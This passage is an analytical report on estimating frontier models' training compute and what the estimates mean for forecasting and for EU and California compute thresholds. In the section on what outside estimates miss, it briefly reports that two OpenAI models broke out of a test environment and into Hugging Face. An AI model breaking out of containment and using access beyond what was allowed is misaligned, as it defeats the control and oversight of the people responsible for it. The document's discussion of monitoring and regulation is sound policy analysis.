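Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives some independent support for lower utilisation. It fitted a model of serving speed to 111 tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and got 65 percent of rated speed for arithmetic but only 30 percent for memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes the effect of time chips spend communicating. Memory limits output, and output accounts for most of the serving cost, so Nesov's original 70 percent for bandwidth looks optimistic.

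Nesov adjusted several assumptions to fit one new number, and other combinations fit it equally well. At 120 tokens per parameter, any model with up to about 370 billion active parameters stays under 10²⁶ FLOPs. A model with 100 billion, the speed method's estimate, would stay under it even at 1,600 tokens per parameter. The disclosure is more consistent with the lower estimates of active parameters but doesn't distinguish between them. It hardly affects the estimates of total parameters, because Nesov's 3 trillion for Opus comes from the memory of Amazon's chips.

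The largest models may be exceptions to the claim. Nesov reads "most" as consistent with Mythos and Fable exceeding 10²⁶ FLOPs, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. But the earlier estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Mythos 5 relied on similar assumptions about chips and precision. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5 is now 3 × 10²⁶, which at 60 tokens per parameter would mean about 900 billion active parameters instead of 1.3 trillion.

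Nesov also infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining the same model between releases. If so, only some versions have the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters, and the formula would underestimate the compute of later versions.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

A model can improve because its developer used more compute or because better methods got more out of the same compute. Forecasters combine the two into "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If they know how much effective compute grew but overestimate how much actual compute grew, they will underestimate how much more efficient the algorithms became.

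Measuring growth in model ability doesn't require compute figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It predicts each model's score on each benchmark from the model's ability, the benchmark's difficulty and a slope. Many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, so the fit can also compare models with no benchmark in common. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 0.67.

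Dividing that gain between compute and algorithms does require compute figures. Epoch AI combines the ability trend with data on each model's training compute to estimate the two contributions statistically. For closed models, much of the compute data consists of outside estimates.

If every compute estimate is off by the same factor, for example four times too high, the estimated growth rate is still correct. But it will be wrong if the error changes over time, which is likely, because companies disclosed more about early models than recent ones.

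If forecasters know the training compute of a model from two years ago but overestimate today's fourfold, the size of Nesov's correction to Opus, they will think compute grew fourfold a year when it only doubled each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. Combined with fourfold growth in compute, that makes effective compute grow 24-fold a year, with algorithms accounting for 56 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute only doubled each year, algorithms must have improved 12-fold a year to produce the same 24-fold growth, and their share rises to 78 percent.

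These numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't measure Anthropic's progress. But both shares are close to the range that forecasters gave before the disclosure. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of about 60 to 80 percent for algorithms' share of AI progress. McCandlish's claim that many recent gains came from algorithms therefore fits the published estimates, and the new compute figure mainly supports their upper end.

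Another estimate doesn't depend on the compute of closed models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance and divided out the falling price of hardware, which left an improvement of about threefold a year. This rate measures how much cheaper models became to run, while Ho and colleagues measured how much less compute they took to train, so the two rates don't have to match.

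The measured gain from a new method also depends on the scale of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOPs and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An outsider who is wrong about how much compute a company uses will also misjudge how much each new method helps it. Davidson thinks the companies largely avoid this problem because they probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale changes little in that time.

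Algorithmic progress can be expensive even when training a model takes little compute. On H100s running at 40 percent of their rated BF16 speed, 10²⁶ FLOPs take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that went to serving customers, but some paid for experiments to find better methods. A forecast of Anthropic's total computing needs based on the size of its final training runs would be far too low.

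Responses to the disclosure focused on how soon other developers could catch up. backslashN pointed to Plan A, a proposal in which governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to train dangerous models, so that developers could safely publish their algorithms. If strong models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, clusters too small to monitor could train dangerous models sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

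Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and methods developed since save a factor of three, a rival using them would still need 10²⁶ FLOPs to match it. McCandlish drew a different lesson for forecasts, which is that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

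### Price trends

Forecasting what customers will pay doesn't require estimates of model size. A forecaster chooses a benchmark score and tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

Epoch AI tracked how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks over about three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 answered 33 percent of them correctly in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 answered 53 percent correctly for $0.12 per million tokens. Across all the benchmarks and score levels, the annual decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would continue.

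Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found a much slower decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They give three reasons for the difference. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token, and newer models often use many more tokens. Their data begin in April 2024, after the steep early declines, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The rate of price decline still depends heavily on model ability. On the same science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-performing group of models and only 1.7-fold for the weakest. For software engineering, the data covered only 19 models, too few to establish that prices fell.

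The difference between the studies compounds over time, since a 10-fold annual decline cuts the price by a factor of 1,000 in three years and a 40-fold decline cuts it by a factor of 64,000. The slower rate is the safer basis for a forecast because it tracks the cost of a finished task, which matters more to customers than the price per token. A newer Epoch AI report, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026), found that prices at a fixed level of performance were falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology.

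Users' bills may still not fall. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running a benchmark on the models of the day had stayed flat or risen, because people chose larger models that reason for longer.

Price trends also can't show how fast serving costs are falling. OpenAI's 80 percent price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna would look like a large improvement in such data, though part of it may have come from a thinner margin. Profit forecasts have to separate cost reductions from margin cuts, and for closed models that again requires an estimate of the model's size.

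### Serving capacity and demand

Size estimates matter more for forecasting whether there will be enough chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world's NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That rate depends on which model the chips run, and Epoch AI didn't know the sizes of closed models. It therefore assumed that every chip served Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, at a speed of at least 35 tokens per second per user.

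The calculation starts from the same two limits as Pope's, arithmetic and memory. It then allows for two ways of using idle hardware. Chips can process one user's prompt while they wait for memory to generate another's answer, and speculative decoding can triple the output of each pass. After adjusting for measured performance, Epoch AI got these capacities:

| Input and output tokens per request | Capacity, output tokens per second |
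|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion |

Epoch AI estimated demand at 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens per second by extending reported token use by Meta and Apple employees to every programmer who uses AI daily. Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while token counts from Google and from the whole industry were growing about 10-fold.

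At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity grows about 2.9-fold a year. If capacity is 6 billion tokens per second and demand is 4 billion, demand would overtake capacity in under five months. If capacity is 20 billion and demand is 0.2 billion, it would take more than four years. With long prompts and high demand, capacity would already be too small.

These dates depend on the assumed model size. If the average model took three times as much computing per token as Kimi K2.6, capacity would be a third as large and the shortage would come about a year earlier. If it had 14 times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6, as in Nesov's revised estimate for Opus, and capacity fell in proportion, the shortage would come about two and a half years earlier. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 is much larger than Kimi K2.6 and that GPT-5.4 mini is somewhat smaller.

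The growth rates don't depend on that assumption, so the conclusion that demand is catching up is more reliable than any predicted date. The least certain input to that conclusion is the 10-fold growth in demand. If most of the new tokens come from small models, such as those that write search summaries, demand for computing is growing more slowly than the token counts.

### Model sizes to 2031

Of the forecasts, Nesov's projections of the largest models to 2031 depend most on absolute sizes. They combine expected training budgets with the memory of announced and expected chips.

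| Year | Pretraining compute | Active parameters | Sparsity | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 8 | 10 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 30 | 240 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 30 | 1,400 trillion |

Part of this growth comes from a shortage of text. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs would need 400 trillion tokens at 240 tokens per active parameter. Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality text. Developers can repeat their data, and up to about five repetitions work almost as well as new text.

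Beyond that, Nesov expects them to spend some of the extra compute on larger models. By 2031 the projected model would have only about 16 training tokens per active parameter and be four times as large as it would be with unlimited data.

Nesov estimates prices for models of these sizes with the same method as for Mythos 5. At a gross margin of 70 percent, the 2028 model would sell for $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens, and the 2031 model for $30 and $150. These prices are 1.4 and 3 times those of Mythos 5, while the models have 24 and 140 times as many total parameters. Prices rise less than size partly because sparsity increases, so active parameters grow only 6-fold and 37-fold. Nesov also assumes a lower margin than the 88 to 89 percent estimated for Mythos 5, and expects newer chips to roughly halve the cost of arithmetic.

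After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov lowered the compute expected for the company's next large pretraining run from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs to about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Part of that fourfold cut comes from the change from FP8 to BF16 operations. Anthropic has delayed the run to January 2027.

In Nesov's later figures, 11 times the compute gives six times the active size, which implies that active size grows roughly as the three-quarter power of compute once data run short. If the 2028 run also used a quarter of the projected compute, its model would be about 2.8 times smaller, with about 85 trillion total parameters. If the 2031 figure were too high by the same factor, the growth from 2028 to 2031 would stay the same.

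One critic argues that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises as training runs grow, which would make the future models even smaller. Nesov replies that the evidence comes from experiments of at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and assumes a roughly stable ratio. Those experiments give little support to either assumption, because the projected run for 2031 is about 70 million times larger.

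## What the estimates can do for regulators of computing power

Regulators, like forecasters, need to know how much computing went into training a model, and developers seldom publish that figure. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, and California sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Reaching the EU threshold would take about 3,200 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their rated BF16 speed, at a cost of roughly $14 million.

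### The EU's line at 10²⁵ FLOPs

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs carries "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the label to a smaller model on other technical criteria. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold. This duty also covers open-source models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, although the Act exempts many of them from other requirements.

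The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has these duties. As PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* summarises the counting rule, the total includes all computing that directly contributes to changing the parameters, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by other models). Developers can track their hardware or count the operations that the model's architecture requires. Counting operations is the same calculation that forecasters use, at about six FLOPs per active parameter for each training token. The hardware calculation is:

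> training compute = chips × seconds × rated FLOPs per second × share of that rate achieved

Developers can do these calculations from their logs, while outsiders have to guess the inputs. Under the guidelines, a developer's figure should therefore be accurate to within 30 percent, and the developer has to keep a record of how it was calculated.

A model's undisclosed training compute can also matter to other companies that modify the model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company can take on the developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The GPAI guidelines provide fallback thresholds for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure.

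The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to make changes, and impose fines (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission also has a public complaints form and a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers.

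### California's line at 10²⁶ FLOPs

California's SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification. It does not require developers to send the state a compute figure. According to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A developer that thinks it is below the compute threshold can do neither, and the state has no declaration to check.

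Under the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and assessments of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. The law keeps both out of public records and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), does acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

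The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page now invites public comment on how the law defines a frontier model and a frontier developer. These definitions could matter outside California because New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### Which models are over the line

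Epoch AI has compiled the best-known public list of models above 10²⁵ FLOPs. It searched new releases from the leading companies, benchmark rankings (including two that focus on Chinese models) and the most downloaded open models. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models that it believed were above that threshold and another 22 that it thought were below it but couldn't rule out.

Epoch AI graded nine of the 33 entries on the list as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. The nine high-precision entries came from developers such as Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, which had disclosed more about their models. None came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies regulators most want to know about.

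Where a developer disclosed too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it used models with known training compute to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute, then read off the compute that matched the closed model's score. Its estimate was the median across benchmarks. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.

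In two of the seven tests, the estimate put a model on the wrong side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵. One of the Llama 3 models took 6.3 × 10²⁴, and its estimate was 2 × 10²⁵. Both models used less compute than is typical for their scores, so the method overestimated how much they used.

A regulator also needs to know how many models to expect. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number released by the end of 2028. They expected the world's total AI computing to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 40 percent of it would train publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided that share among models of different sizes as it was divided from 2017 to 2023, when most training compute went to models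 within a factor of ten of the largest run.

| Training compute | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOPs | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOPs | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models that the laws will cover may be higher or lower than these figures. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU won't regulate models sold only in China, for example, and may not count video generators as general-purpose models. Companies that modify other developers' models could add to the number covered.

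Anthropic's accounts suggest that the forecast of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOPs may be too high. At $2 per chip-hour, ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost about $1.4 billion, or 7 percent of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Kumar and Manning assumed that training released models takes a 40 percent share. One company is a small sample, and Anthropic may have trained some of its largest models with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. But if its rivals also use most of their computing for experiments and serving customers, fewer models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOPs than forecast.

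Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. At the median, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a regulator would need to know the compute of the largest run, which is usually the most closely guarded figure. In December 2026, Nesov's guesses for the training compute of Anthropic's biggest models fell from 1.3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. If those were the largest runs in the world, a single forum comment would have lowered the threshold from 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

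### How close is too close to call

If an outside estimate of training compute is accurate to within a factor of three, an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs means the true value is between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but California's threshold falls inside it.

| Outside estimate | Range at 3× | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 to 6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
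| 10²⁵ | 0.3 to 3 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | Below |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 to 15 × 10²⁵ | Above | Unclear |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 to 15 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

If the factor of three is a 90 percent range and the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the model estimated at 5 × 10²⁵ has about a 15 percent chance of being over California's threshold. That is a good reason to ask the developer, but far from enough to prove that it broke the law. A developer that knew its own figure to within 30 percent could be certain that the model was between the two thresholds.

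A factor of three is also optimistic for an estimate based on model size, because a threefold error in active parameters becomes a ninefold error in compute. The range around 5 × 10²⁵ would then run from 6 × 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ and include both thresholds. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 has a narrower range, 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, but it still includes California's threshold, and Epoch AI grades the estimate as speculative.

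### Screening, checking and looking abroad

Outside estimates are most useful for deciding which developers to ask for information. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A list like Epoch AI's would let a unit that small compare the notifications it has received with the models that probably needed one. In California, where developers declare nothing, such a list may be the only starting point.

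A regulator that screens models using these estimates has to set its threshold for inquiries well below the legal one. To catch most models over 10²⁶ FLOPs with estimates accurate to within a factor of three, it would have to ask about every model estimated above 3.3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's list has 11 such models, and only Opus 4 and Grok 3 have central estimates over 10²⁶. The other nine inquiries would probably be unnecessary, which is acceptable if each is only a letter. Full investigations of all 11 would waste most of the screening unit's time.

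Estimates can also show that a declared figure is implausible. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, just under the EU's threshold. If the model's speed and price suggest 100 billion active parameters, the declaration implies about 13 trillion training tokens, or 130 per parameter, which is ordinary. If they suggest 650 billion, it implies only 2 trillion tokens, or about 3 per parameter. No developer would knowingly train a model that large on so little text, so either the estimate or the declaration is wrong, and the regulator should ask for the training logs.

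The check works only for large discrepancies. Anthropic's statement in December 2026 showed that Nesov's estimate for Opus 4.x was probably at least three times too high. A regulator who had trusted that estimate would have suspected an honest developer of under-reporting.

Estimates also help regulators assess developers they can't question. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, but a government planning export controls or negotiating a treaty also wants to know about companies that don't sell there. Epoch AI used only benchmark scores to estimate that training Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, is more precise because Epoch AI had a parameter count and the size of the training data. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, which shows the models' size but not the number of training tokens.

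### What outside estimates miss

A model that a company uses only internally has no public price, and outsiders cannot measure its speed. Yet some of the most worrying incidents may involve such models. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Timing the public API's responses would not have revealed the incident sooner.

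Companies also control the prices and speeds that outsiders use to estimate a model's size. OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna lowered one estimate of its size about 25-fold, and Anthropic serves the same Opus model at two speeds. There is no public evidence that a company has set a price or speed to make a model look small. But if regulators started to rely on these signals, a developer near a legal threshold would have a motive to do so and could do it without breaking any rule.

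Training after pretraining is even harder to detect because it adds compute without adding parameters. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to pretrain a model and the same amount again for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over California's threshold, but an estimate based on the model's size would capture only the pretraining half. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. It expected reasoning training to become the larger share soon.

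Outside totals and legal totals also count different things. Epoch AI includes the compute for pretraining and post-training but not for generating synthetic data, which the EU counts. For Microsoft's small Phi-4 model, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute, so an outside estimate could be right about everything else and still fall short of the legal figure.

Distillation creates a gap in the law as well as in the estimates. Epoch AI notes that current rules typically count the compute used to train the smaller "student" model but not the larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities for about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. A company could therefore train one model above a regulatory compute threshold and sell several capable models distilled from it that fall below the threshold.

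### The argument over where to put the line

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train reopened the question of whether 10²⁶ is the right regulatory threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that a rule based on 10²⁶ alone could miss quite capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect it more than them, and considers that reasonable.

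A lower threshold would also make outside screening easier for the strongest models. An estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs leaves it unclear whether a model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶, but puts it clearly above 10²⁵. The uncertain cases would instead be smaller models, which are more numerous. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, about twice as many models exceed 10²⁵ by 2028 as exceed 10²⁶. A 10²⁵ run costs only about $14 million, which many startups can afford. California's revenue test would spare most of those startups the heaviest duties, but the state would still have to work out which companies the law covers.

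McCandlish also wants rules to depend on what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as on the size of a single run. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss and agree not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A loss limit would therefore miss that part of training, just as a size estimate does. It would also be harder for outsiders to check, because measuring loss requires token probabilities from the raw pretrained model.

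Others drew a gloomier conclusion from the same statement. backslashN argued about Plan A that if strong models need less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters have less time to work. To catch a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, monitors would have to find about 32,000 H100s running for three months, or 8,000 running for a year. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, they would have to find 800 H100s running for a year, which is a hundred ordinary eight-chip servers.

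If Nesov is right that a model as strong as Fable 5 still needs around 10²⁶ FLOPs, and one as strong as Fable 5.2 needs more, being able to find clusters of several thousand chips is still useful to regulators. The disagreement is mostly about how long this will stay true. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithms improve sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Monitoring would give regulators more time, but the clusters they need to find would get steadily smaller.

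### Asking the companies instead

Mandatory disclosure gives a regulator a better figure than any outside method because the developer already knows the figure. It can also cover reinforcement learning, synthetic data and models that never go on sale. Its weakness is that the company writes the report. Moses argues that developers' risk reports consistently understate threats and leave out important information, and wants companies to accept more independent evaluators.

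California has moved in that direction. One new law creates a class of state-approved verifiers that companies can choose to use, and another sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that would go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, wider incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face incident.

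Auditors can also answer questions that outsiders can't. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government slow the development of new models by requiring AI companies to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research. Enforcing this would require knowing how a company divides its chips from week to week, whereas Anthropic's public accounts combine training and serving in one line. The proposal relies on auditors with the access of a trusted employee, though it suggests interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

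Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to voluntarily embed people from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how the company allocates its computing power. An evaluator in that position could read a model's training compute from the logs in an afternoon. But a company that wanted to hide a large training run would be the least likely to volunteer for such an arrangement.

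Outside estimates require no one's permission, so they are useful even where better methods exist. An auditor who knows that outsiders estimate a model's training compute at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs will look more closely at a declaration of 8 × 10²⁴. If a developer is subject to neither EU nor California rules and publishes nothing about its training, outside estimates may be a regulator's only evidence besides intelligence reports.
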